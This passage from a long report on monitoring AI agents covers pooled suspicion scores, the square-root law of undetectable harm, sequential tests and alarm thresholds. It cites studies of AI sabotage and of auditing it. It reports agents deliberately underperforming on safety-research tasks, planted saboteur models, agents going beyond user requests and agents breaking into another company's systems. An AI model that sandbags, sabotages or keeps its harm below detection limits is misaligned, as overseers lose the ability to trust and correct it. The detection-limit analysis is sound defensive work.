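Brown and colleagues mixed harmful activity into simulated traffic with 100 times as many harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, their monitor caught 65.8% of the harmful campaigns, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. At a looser setting, their monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. With only 10 times as many harmless conversations, its recall was 81–87%, compared with 75% for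 the ordinary monitor at a similar false positive rate.

The improvement is useful but fairly modest, and the paper reports that it shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. In a sample of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless ones. Two months of testing by people with full access to the monitor showed that related requests could end up in different groups, and that ambiguous old examples could stay in a group and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to consider several nearby groups at once and to show the second model only the most suspicious contexts.

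For a company's own agents, grouping by meaning is probably unnecessary in a case like the hire payments, because the runs share a bank account and code can add up the payments across all of them. Grouping by meaning is more useful when related actions have no account, file or supplier in common.

### Choosing what to record

An overseer can start from the rules the agent has to follow and list the facts needed to check each one. For the spending limit, these are the limit and the amount, payee, purpose and date of every payment. The record has to include every payment, because leaving out any one of the four brings the total down to $9,000. Where payments go through a single tool, using code to copy each call is safer than relying on a model to notice each payment. Comparing the total with the bank statement would catch payments made some other way.

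The record should describe what an action did, and the agent's own description is weak evidence of that. If the agent labels a hire payment "refund" and the extractor copies the label, the equipment total will omit the payment. Ben-Levi and colleagues addressed this in their scoring model's prompt: "Judge semantics and data flow, not the agent's label for them."

Who chooses the categories matters just as much. In *Paranoid Monitors*, the same people designed the violations and the fields for detecting them. Overseers don't have that advantage when an agent may do something unexpected. RGE has a model derive its list from the user's task, which adapts to new work but can leave out a company rule the user never mentioned. LivePlan lets its operators add new warning signs. Anthropic's summariser has a list of known harms and an instruction to report other clearly harmful behaviour, and it flagged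 attempts to buy ingredients for explosives even though the list didn't cover them. The monitored agent shouldn't choose the fields, and it seems best to combine fixed fields for known rules with an open field for anything else that looks wrong.

Errors in the record that understate an amount are harder to catch than errors that overstate it. If the extractor writes $30,000 instead of $3,000, the resulting alarm leads someone to the cited step, and they can correct the figure. If it writes $300, the total stays below the limit, so no alarm follows and nobody looks at the step. A summary carried forward then repeats the mistake in every later window, because each version is built from the previous one. Periodically rebuilding the record from the original transcript limits how far the mistake can spread, but requires reading the transcript again. When Anthropic's reviewers checked a summary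 that seemed to show misuse, they read a random sample of the user's interactions as well as the cited ones. An overseer could also do this for runs whose records look clean, where a missing entry would otherwise go unnoticed.

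## Adding up weak evidence when no single step is damning

Code can detect the four hire payments by checking the payment record against the owner's limit, but the building firm's underpriced jobs break no such limit. When each harmful act could pass for an honest mistake, the only evidence may be that the steps look very slightly worse on average than they should. A monitor can still detect this by pooling its suspicion scores over thousands of steps, because random errors partly cancel while a consistent shift adds up.

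### A simple model of pooling

Suppose an honest agent's steps get suspicion scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sabotage raises the average by a small amount, δ. If δ is 0.05, a random harmful step outscores a random harmless one only 51.4% of the time, so a single score is almost useless.

The monitor adds up the scores of all *n* steps. Sabotage raises the total by *n*δ, but the standard deviation of the total grows only as √*n*, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The separation between sabotaged and honest runs, in standard deviations of the total, is therefore

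> separation = *n*δ / √*n* = δ√*n*

For a false positive rate of 1%, the overseer sets the alarm 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. With δ at 0.05, the results are:

| Steps | Rise in the total | Standard deviation of the total | Separation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 32 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 99.6% |

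Recall reaches 90% at about 5,200 steps. A better monitor that doubled δ to 0.1 would need only a quarter as many.

The same method works for the firm's pricing, with errors in place of scores. An honest agent gets about 20 of the 400 jobs wrong, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the agent that gets 60 wrong is more than nine standard deviations above that average. An agent that got 30 wrong would be only 2.3 above it. But if honest errors are as often too high as too low, and the ten extra errors are all too low, the owner can count only the low prices. This agent would have 20 of them, compared with an average of 10 for an honest agent, which is a difference of 3.2 standard deviations. All of this requires someone to work out which prices are wrong.

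### The square-root law

The formula also implies a limit on how much harm can stay hidden. If the separation is held at a constant *c*, δ must shrink to *c*/√*n*, so the total shift, *n*δ, is *c*√*n*. A run 100 times as long therefore allows only ten times as much harm at the same risk of detection.

This square-root law comes from research on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary files such as photographs. A file four times as large can hold only twice as much hidden data at the same chance of detection, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) explains. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) dates the conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006.

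The simplest version of the theorem treats a picture as *n* independent random bits, some of which a hidden message of size *m* disturbs. As *n* grows, a detector that just counts the 1s becomes arbitrarily accurate if *m* grows faster than √*n*, but every possible detector does little better than guessing if *m* grows more slowly. The proof of the second case uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence the data contain for telling two distributions apart. In the scoring model, this divergence equals *n*δ²/2, which stays constant if δ shrinks as 1/√*n*.

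The total variation distance in Xu's formula is at most the square root of half the divergence. With δ at 0.05 and 100 steps, the divergence is 0.125, so the distance is at most 0.25 and no test of these scores can have a balanced accuracy above 62.5%.

Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends the proof to data in which each element depends on the one before, but still assumes that the hidden changes are independent of one another. Ker reports that real detectors' performance also followed the law. But *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because some reasonable models allow hidden content to grow in proportion to *n*. This happens, for example, if the altered data have exactly the same distribution as ordinary data,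 in which case δ is zero and pooling finds nothing at any length.

*Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, notes that such perfect imitation requires knowing the distribution of ordinary data. Ker doubts that this is realistic for photographs, and it seems hard for an agent's work too. Even if each bad price looks exactly like an honest mistake, the total number of mistakes rises if the agent adds bad prices to the mistakes it would have made anyway.

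According to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), the law isn't usable as it stands, because a plain picture hides far less than a richly textured one of the same size. Similarly, 1,000 steps of routine data entry would probably hide less than 1,000 steps of messy debugging. The law also measures only how suspicious errors look, not how much money they lose. An underpriced million-dollar contract may look no more suspicious than an underpriced garden wall, so an overseer should give more weight to errors on expensive jobs.

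### When only a few steps are harmful

Suppose instead that only 5 steps are harmful and each raises its score by 2. Each is much easier to detect than a harmful step in the first example, but together they raise the total by only 10, however long the run is. As the run grows from 100 steps to 10,000, the standard deviation of the total rises from 10 to 100, so the separation falls from 1 to 0.1 and recall falls from about 9% to 1.3%.

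For rare but conspicuous harm, the monitor can use the highest single score instead of the total. If each of the 5 harmful steps scored 5 standard deviations higher than it otherwise would, the highest score would catch 99% of such runs at 10,000 steps, while the total would catch 2%. But longer honest runs tend to have higher maximum scores, so the alarm level has to rise from 3.7 standard deviations at 100 steps to about 4.75 at 10,000.

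*Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) found the same effect in radio. A listener who doesn't know which of *T* time slots might contain a transmission has to check them all, and needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. As a result, about √log *T* times as much can go unnoticed in a slot. This factor grows slowly, rising by about 40% when the number of slots goes from 100 to 10,000.

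Many cases lie between these extremes. Suppose 50 of 10,000 steps are harmful and each raises its score by 2.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, an alarm based on the total score catches 14% of such runs, and one based on the highest score catches about 46%. Counting the steps that score above 3 works much better, because an honest run has about 13.5 of them and a run like this has about 29. An alarm set at 24 such steps catches about 86% of the harmful runs.

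The overseer wouldn't normally know that 3 is a good cutoff. A method called higher criticism tries many cutoffs and uses the one with the most surprising count:

> HC = the largest value, over all cutoffs, of (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − expected/*n*))

"Observed" is the number of steps above the cutoff, and "expected" is the number an honest agent would average. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in class notes in 1976. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) proves that, for large *n*, the method succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even though using that test requires knowing how many steps are harmful and how much their scores rise. Trying many cutoffs requires a higher alarm level, so the method would catch somewhat fewer runs than a single cutoff of 3 chosen by a lucky guess.

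Higher criticism doesn't help in the example with 5 harmful steps that each raise their scores by 2. At 10,000 steps, no test could have a balanced accuracy above about 59%. The method also depends on knowing how often honest steps get high scores. If 0.3% of them score above 3, rather than the 0.135% the bell curve implies, an honest run has about 30 such steps and looks just like the sabotaged one.

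### When the benign baseline is uncertain

The same problem affects the plain total. Suppose the overseer's estimate of the honest average is uncertain by 0.05 per step, perhaps because this month's jobs are harder than usual. This error is the same at every step, so it doesn't cancel. If τ is the uncertainty in the baseline, then

> separation = *n*δ / √(*n* + *n*²τ²)

In the first example, 10,000 harmful steps raise the total by 500. But an honest run's total could now easily be 500 higher too. The combined standard deviation is about 510, so the separation falls from 5 to about 1, and recall falls from 99.6% to 9%. As the run gets longer, the separation approaches but never exceeds δ/τ, which is 1 here.

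Radio engineers have met the same limit. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, show that when the noise is slightly uncertain, there is a signal strength below which a detector can't be robust, however long it listens. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies this to recordings of brain activity:

> lowest detectable ratio of signal to noise = ρ − 1/ρ

Here ρ is the factor by which the noise may differ from its estimate. If the estimate could be 5% too low, ρ is 1.05 and the limit is about 0.1. A signal with less than a tenth of the noise's power then can't be detected reliably, even in a very long recording.

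The square-root law also fails when the noise level is uncertain. Che and colleagues proved that the amount that can pass unnoticed grows as √*n* when everyone knows the noise level exactly, but can grow in proportion to *n* when the level could lie anywhere in a known range. A run 100 times as long could then contain 100 times as much undetected harm, instead of ten times as much.

An overseer can reduce τ by measuring more honest work. An average over 400 independent honest steps has an uncertainty of 0.05, the figure in the example. With 10,000 steps the uncertainty falls to 0.01, and the separation rises back to 3.5. But more data from house extensions won't show how often an honest agent makes mistakes on a hospital. To address this, the overseer can give a trusted agent the same jobs and compare the two agents' scores on each one, so that a job's difficulty affects both. This roughly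 doubles the cost of the work, and the comparison would be poor if the trusted agent were much weaker.

The overseer could also compare agents with one another. Wu (2019), in *Steganographer Identification*, warns that a detector trained on pictures from one source may flag an innocent person whose pictures come from another. Many methods therefore look for the person whose files differ most from everyone else's. Comparing agents this way would suit a company that uses models from several developers. If all its agents are copies of one model, they may share a tendency to sabotage, and then none would stand out.

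### Errors that many steps share

The monitor's errors may also fail to cancel, for instance if it is slightly too suspicious of every command in an unfamiliar programming language. If the errors in each pair of scores have a correlation of *r*, the separation can't exceed δ/√*r*, however many steps the run has. With δ at 0.05 and a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 0.5, which is the separation that 100 independent steps would give.

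Errors shared only within a short stretch of the run are less damaging. If all 50 steps in each window have the same error, 10,000 steps count as only 200 independent ones, and the separation is 0.7 instead of 5. But the separation still grows with the length of the run.

An overseer can measure the effect by scoring many honest runs from start to finish and seeing how much their totals vary. If totals over 10,000 steps vary by 300 rather than 100, the separation in the first example falls to 1.7 and recall to about 25%. This variation also includes differences in difficulty between runs, so it covers part of the uncertainty in the baseline. The measurement requires many long runs that somebody is confident are honest.

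### Tests that run during the work

Adding up the evidence only at the end of a run is too late to stop the agent partway through. Comparing the running total with the same alarm level after every step causes too many false alarms, because an honest agent's total has thousands of chances to cross that level by accident.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, solves this with a likelihood ratio. After each step, the monitor divides the probability of the scores so far under sabotage by their probability under honest work. In the scoring model, a score of *x* adds δ*x* − δ²/2 to the logarithm of the ratio. For a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, the monitor raises the alarm when the ratio exceeds 90 and clears the run when it falls below about 0.1. With δ at 0.05, it needs about 3,060 steps on average to reach a verdict on a sabotaging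 agent and 1,780 on an honest one. The fixed-length test needs 5,200 for the same error rates.

Clearing a run is risky, though, because the agent could begin its sabotage afterwards. A test called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps watching:

> *S* now = the larger of 0 and (*S* before + score − δ/2)

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* passes a fixed level. Honest work lowers *S* but never below 0, so a long honest period can't offset evidence of later sabotage. With δ at 0.05 and the alarm level at about 143, a false alarm occurs roughly once per million honest steps, or in about 1% of runs of 10,000 steps. On average, the test detects sabotage about 4,900 steps after it begins. For runs of 100,000 steps, keeping the false alarm rate at 1% of runs raises the average delay only to about 6,700 steps. A plain total over 100,000 steps would have a 23% chance of catching an agent that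 sabotaged only the last 10,000.

Unlike RGE's fading score, CUSUM keeps accumulating evidence for as long as the sabotage continues. It still needs an accurate baseline. If the honest average is 0.05 higher than the overseer believes, the test raises an alarm on an honest agent as quickly as on a sabotaging one.

Real scores also depend on one another in ways that the simple model ignores. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for AI agents that allows for this. The test was designed to predict whether an agent would fail its task, not to detect sabotage. For each step number, a small classifier trained on completed runs estimates from the scores so far how likely the run is to fail, and the method converts that estimate into a likelihood ratio. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would guarantee that it had at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding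 100 in a successful run, however long the run lasted.

Since the learned ratio is only an estimate, the method sets its alarm threshold using a separate set of successful runs. It records the highest ratio each run reached and picks a threshold that very few runs exceeded. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the overseer needs about 300 successful runs to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 1%.

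On questions that require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of up to 40%. Their method flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones, while an alarm based on the raw scores flagged 84% and 60%. On mathematics problems, with a 30% limit, the method stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. These false positive rates would be far too high for a monitor that interrupts people. The runs were also very short. Training a separate classifier for each of 10,000 steps would be impractical, so a long run would need some summary of the earlier scores.

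### How well auditors judge single cases

How much evidence goes into one judgement depends on the work. In the most relevant tests, which are about AI research, each case is a whole project. Auditing Sabotage Bench, by Gan and colleagues (April 2026), tests whether auditors can find sabotage in nine machine-learning codebases. It scores them by AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark), on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best auditor reached about 0.77, and people assisted by language models were also unreliable.

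A later study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), had auditors examine the full history of each project. An expert human researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly and also produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five human auditors completed 104 audits, with 90 minutes for each, help from AI models and the option of running their own experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a margin of error that includes chance (0.5). At one threshold, they caught 51% of the sabotaged cases and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones.

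The AI auditors, which could not run experiments, scored higher than the human auditors. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.743 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.731, but with only 22 projects, these leads could be due to chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much pooling could help. If suspicion scores follow a bell curve, Astra's AUROC of 0.743 means that the average scores of sabotaged and honest projects differ by about 0.92 standard deviations. If errors are also independent and the baseline is known, an overseer could reach 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate by pooling Astra's scores on 16 projects, if the agent had sabotaged all of them. With scores as weak as the human auditors', the overseer would need about 126 projects. If the agent had sabotaged only one project in ten, the overseer would need about 1,500 even with Astra's scores.

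Pooling several audits of the same project helps less, because auditors tend to miss the same things. Shenoy and colleagues scored audits on whether they identified how a project had gone wrong, giving half credit for a partial diagnosis. A single human audit scored 21.9% on average. The best diagnoses from two audits scored 33.9%, and the best from all the human audits of a project scored 47.0%. These gains assume that someone can tell the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones. All the human and AI audits together failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 planted problems.

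However, an overseer who pools scores may not need to know what is wrong. On the two attacks the researcher had expected to be hardest to catch, no auditor identified any of the problems, yet the human AUROC was 0.75. Two attacks are far too few to rely on, but the result suggests that auditors can sense something wrong with a project before they can explain it.

### Poor work or sabotage?

A high total shows that the work is worse than it should be, but not why. An old price list or a weaker model would raise the firm's error count. Honest research also contains mistakes and dead ends, and Shenoy and colleagues point out that finding a flaw doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Surprising results aren't much better as evidence, since only about 40% of researchers' predictions were fully correct when they tried to predict the outcomes of six of the honest experiments.

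The objection is right about totals, but the pattern of errors can be more informative. If prices are wrong only for one customer, or nearly always too low, carelessness is a less convincing explanation. A more powerful check is to give the agent two sets of tasks that differ only in something that should not affect its performance. Shenoy and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model said it intended to withhold help.

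This kind of comparison also removes most of the uncertainty in the baseline, because it compares the agent with itself. It can't distinguish a plan from a habit the model picked up in training, but the gap matters in either case to an overseer deciding whether to rely on Astra for safety research.

### When correcting the average is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, generalized this idea in his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a setting low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little. The overseer can then keep evaluating the model's work and training the model on the results. If the model starts doing worse, for whatever reason, its evaluations fall and further training corrects it before the losses become serious. Good average performance is enough there, so the overseer never has to prove intent.

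The firm's ordinary pricing fits this description. If each of the 40 extra underpriced jobs costs $500, the firm loses $20,000 a year, an average of $50 across all 400 jobs. The owner can have someone re-price a random sample of jobs, estimate the average loss, and retrain or replace the agent. If the evaluations are accurate and frequent, sabotage too small for them to detect will cost the firm little.

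The argument doesn't cover concentrated harm. An agent that prices every job perfectly and then deletes the customer records has an excellent average until the deletion. Research can also be riskier than it looks. Most experiments in a safety programme may be low-stakes, as Hebbar's talk assumes of some of this work, but one of them might lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone evaluates it properly.

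The evaluator also has to recognise bad work. If whoever re-prices the jobs uses the same old price for cement, the average looks fine, and training on those evaluations teaches the agent to keep using the old price. Shenoy and colleagues found that even auditors who identified the problem often had little confidence in their diagnosis and listed incorrect ones alongside it. A team trying to train the behaviour away might therefore not know which examples to use.

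Finally, the overseer needs some idea of how well the model could do. An agent that has underperformed from the start shows no decline, and its best work so far may be well below its ability. Comparing it with other models helps only if one of them is at least as capable.

### Testing the model instead of its transcripts

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it for sabotage in thousands of artificial situations instead of waiting for suspicious work to accumulate. The developer can choose how many situations to use and run a trusted model on the same ones to get a baseline.

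In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditing agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 instructions. A human researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to judge all five.

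He identified every model correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. But the auditing agent's overall summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries and scores for individual transcripts had nearly always flagged sabotage by the other two, and the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As with the 5 harmful steps, a few strong signals disappeared in a large total.

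The baseline also affected the result. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more often than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated agent would have succeeded without a person if the baseline had been the released model. This is encouraging for audits of well-behaved models, but an overseer can't assume that the next model's harmless version will behave as well as the released Claude.

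The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch. All of them sometimes did things that no mistake could explain, and some stated their intention outright. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to find examples. Treutlein and colleagues have not yet tested models whose sabotage looks like slightly poor work, or models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. More test transcripts from the second kind of model would only make the overseer more confident, wrongly, that it is not a saboteur.

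## Setting the alarm threshold and reviewing alerts in time

A suspicion score prevents harm only if the overseer chooses the score that raises an alarm and a person or a program responds before the harm is done. A low threshold catches more harmful runs but gives reviewers more false alarms, and on long runs there can be far more of these than one would expect from the monitor's error rate.

### How false alarms add up over a run

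Suppose a monitor scores every step separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A harmless run of 5,000 steps then gets five false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

> 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The monitor wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless steps, but it still flags nearly every harmless run. To flag only 2% of harmless runs, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 250,000 steps.

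A stricter threshold also misses more harm. If the scores of harmless steps follow a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step puts the threshold 3.1 standard deviations above their average, and a rate of 0.0004% puts it about 4.5 above. If harm raises a step's score by 4 standard deviations, the step would exceed the lower threshold 82% of the time and the higher one only 32%.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose all 50 steps in a window share the same error, perhaps because the agent is working on a file that looks suspicious. A run then has only 100 independent chances of a false alarm, and the monitor flags about 9.5% of harmless runs instead of 99.3%. Each run still averages five false alarms, but they come in batches of 50. If software merges each batch into one alert, reviewers get about one alert for every ten runs. The overseer could then meet the 2% target with a false-alarm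 rate of 0.02% per step, 50 times the rate allowed if errors were independent.

Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of work. If all the false alarms come from the tenth of runs that involve security testing, the monitor can't flag more than 10% of harmless runs, but it may flag almost every run in that tenth. An overseer who knows only the 0.1% figure, and not how the errors are related, can conclude only that the rate per run is between 0.1% and 100%. It is safer to set the threshold using whole harmless runs, much as Sadhuka and colleagues did with successful ones.

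### When harmful runs are rare

If harm is rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate per run. Out of a million runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs, so there are about 111 false alarms for each true one.

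Perfect recall would lower the number of false alarms per true alarm only to 100, while halving the false positive rate would lower it to 56. The share of harmful runs matters even more. In a benchmark where half the transcripts are harmful, the same monitor would raise one false alarm for every 90 true ones, so the share of correct alarms in a benchmark is a very poor predictor of the share reviewers will see in practice.

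At a company with 10,000 runs a day, this monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and roughly one true alarm daily. If each alert takes 15 minutes, review takes 25 hours a day, the work of just over three full-time reviewers, and finding one harmful run takes about 28 hours. Fifteen minutes is optimistic for a long run. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 25 hours to read a 500,000-token transcript, so the reviewer has to rely on the monitor's explanation, the steps it cites and some searching.

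The overseer can also choose a threshold to fit the review time available. The table assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful runs follow bell curves of equal width, with means 3.6 standard deviations apart, which gives the 90% recall in the example.

| False positive rate per run | Recall | False alarms for each true one | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 513 | 125 hours |
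| 1% | 90% | 111 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 70% | 14 | 2.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 46% | 2 | 22 minutes |

Going from the 1% setting to the 0.1% setting cuts review time by about 90%, but the monitor misses another 20 of every 100 harmful runs. The 0.1% setting could still be better if having fewer alerts makes reviewers more careful. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the true alerts when they get 100 alerts a day, and 95% when they get ten. The whole system would then catch 63% of harmful runs at the 1% setting and 66% at the 0.1% setting.

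Those recognition rates are invented, but experience in computer security makes the concern realistic. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They also report that 71% of people in security operations centres experience burnout, and they note that reviewing an agent's work takes knowledge of the field. If a monitor flags a bank's agent for rejecting a client, the reviewer has to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory, and skill at sorting alerts doesn't help much with that. A second model can clear some false alarms before people see them, but it may also discard true cases, as with the two-stage filters described earlier.

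Some monitors have no workable threshold. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the content-judging monitor that did little better than guessing on hidden malicious instructions flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts even at its strictest threshold.

### What Snowflake's reviewers found

Companies rarely publish what happens to their alerts. Snowflake, a cloud data software company, is an exception. It tested a monitor on records of its internal agent sessions, and its reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions. They confirmed 21 (3.4%), classed 2 as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context, and judged the other 561 to be authorised work. These are the vendor's own figures. The monitor is designed to catch people who misuse agents, and Snowflake does not present it as a general detector of misaligned agents, although some of the confirmed cases were agents that went beyond what the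 user had asked for.

That makes about 27 false alarms for each confirmed case. If all 28 uncertain sessions turned out to be bad, the ratio would fall to about 11. Snowflake cautions that the results don't measure accuracy in production, and it doesn't report how many sessions the monitor read. With 90% recall, a ratio of 27 would fit a false positive rate of 1% if one session in 2,400 is harmful, or a rate of 0.1% if one in 24,000 is.

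Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that reviewers needed to see the original request, evidence of who had authorised the work, and the outcome. The kind of action and the model's confidence could not replace this context. For example, if the building firm's agent deletes 300 customer records, the alert looks serious until the reviewer finds the owner's email requesting the deletion. Snowflake now plans to attach such evidence to alerts, which might save more review time than a better model would.

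Snowflake's system also records an empty or garbled answer from the monitor as a failure rather than treating the session as harmless. These failures matter for the figures above because a monitor that fails on 5% of runs can't have a recall above 95%, assuming it fails as often on harmful runs as on others. If very long transcripts cause most of the failures, recall will drop most on the runs that are hardest to check by other means.

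### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a much larger system, for which OpenAI has published figures. By March 2026, the company was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor more than 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor gets the full context, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigns the session a category and a severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

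In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 drew moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, which a small team could review thoroughly. Many of these came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the false positive rate at moderate severity would be at most about 0.005%, even if every alert had been false.

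As with Astra's flags, the low count could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because behaviour that a busy employee notices is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The monitor also performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

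Coverage of 99.9% still leaves 20,000 of 20 million trajectories unmonitored. Most of these come from unusual or local setups, so they are not a random sample. The 99.9% figure also applies only to internal coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

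### Blocking, pausing or reviewing afterwards

OpenAI's March system reviewed sessions after they ended, so it couldn't stop any of the actions in them. A monitor can also check an action before it happens, or follow the run as it happens and pause it, as OpenAI's July trajectory monitor does. Responding earlier can prevent more harm, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive.

| Response | Delay after a harmful action begins | Harm it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
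|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the action | None, because the action waits for the check | The action itself and what follows | One interrupted action |
| Pausing the run | The monitor's reading time, often seconds or minutes | Later steps of the run | A stalled run until someone clears it |
| Reviewing afterwards | The rest of the run and the wait for a reviewer | Repetition in later runs, and damage that can still be undone | The reviewer's time |

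Blocking each step until it has been checked slows down harmless work even when there is no alarm. If each check takes two seconds, checking all 5,000 steps of a run adds 2.8 hours, while checking only the 500 that delete data, send money or change permissions adds 17 minutes. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a selective mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need special permissions and can block them or ask the user before they run. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

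Pausing adds no delay to a run that raises no alarm, but the agent keeps working while the monitor checks its work. If the agent takes a step every ten seconds and the monitor needs a minute, the agent takes six more steps before the pause. If the monitor can only notify a person, who needs 30 minutes to respond, the agent takes 180 steps in those 30 minutes. If review happens only after the run, nobody sees an alert about harm in the first hour of an eight-hour session until more than seven hours later. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A pause after ten minutes would have prevented most of that exposure, although someone could still have copied the data in those ten minutes.

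How quickly the overseer must respond depends on the form of the harm. Only blocking works against an agent that deletes a store of data and its backups in nine seconds. The timber fraud takes more than a week, so a daily review would be fast enough if the monitor detected the plan before the payment. The underpriced jobs cost the building firm about $1,700 a month, so a month's delay in finding them is tolerable. Waiting for more evidence, as the pooling tests do, therefore makes sense for diffuse sabotage, even though it slows the response.

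The overseer also has to decide how high the monitor's score must be before it pauses a run. If an unnecessary pause costs $50 of lost work and there are 111 false alarms for each true one, pausing is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $5,550 of harm on average when the alarm is true. At the stricter setting, with 14 false alarms for each true one, preventing about $700 of harm is enough. One monitor can therefore have two thresholds, a high one for pausing the run and a lower one for sending it to a review queue. The cost of a pause also depends on staffing. If reviewers work only from nine to five, a run paused at six in the evening stays idle for 15 hours.

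### Flags that come too early or too late

Recall doesn't measure whether an alarm leaves time to act. A monitor that flags every harmful run one step after the money has gone has 100% recall. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark therefore also measures when the first flag comes. They define a harm window that opens with the first evidence, meaning the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful, and closes when the agent makes the tool call that carries out the overall harmful goal. Recall then splits into three parts:

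> recall = share flagged before the window + share flagged inside it + share flagged after it

The first flag counts only if it comes after the agent commits to a harmful act and before the harm is complete. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and completes a theft of data at message 68. A first flag at message 40 would count, but one at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

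The stricter measure gives much lower results. On harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, a Gemma 4 monitor that read the full history and judged the tasks as a whole flagged 96% of harmful runs, but at most 17% inside the window. A version that judged the agent's current action flagged 94%, and at most 43% inside the window. Extract-and-evaluate did best, flagging just under 50% inside the window. Even these figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used for testing. When they chose thresholds on separate transcripts, the credit fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

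Almost all the lost credit came from flags that were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Whether an early flag is an error depends on what the overseer does next. If the overseer stops the run, an early flag prevents the harm just as well as one inside the window, but a reviewer who checks the run instead may find nothing wrong yet and let it continue. Some early flags would also stop runs that were never going to do harm. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have started. The start of the window is also debatable, since two models that labelled it independently chose the same message in only 67.5% of 40 transcripts. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the credit by 14 to 27 points, which suggests that many of the early flags were only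 slightly too early.

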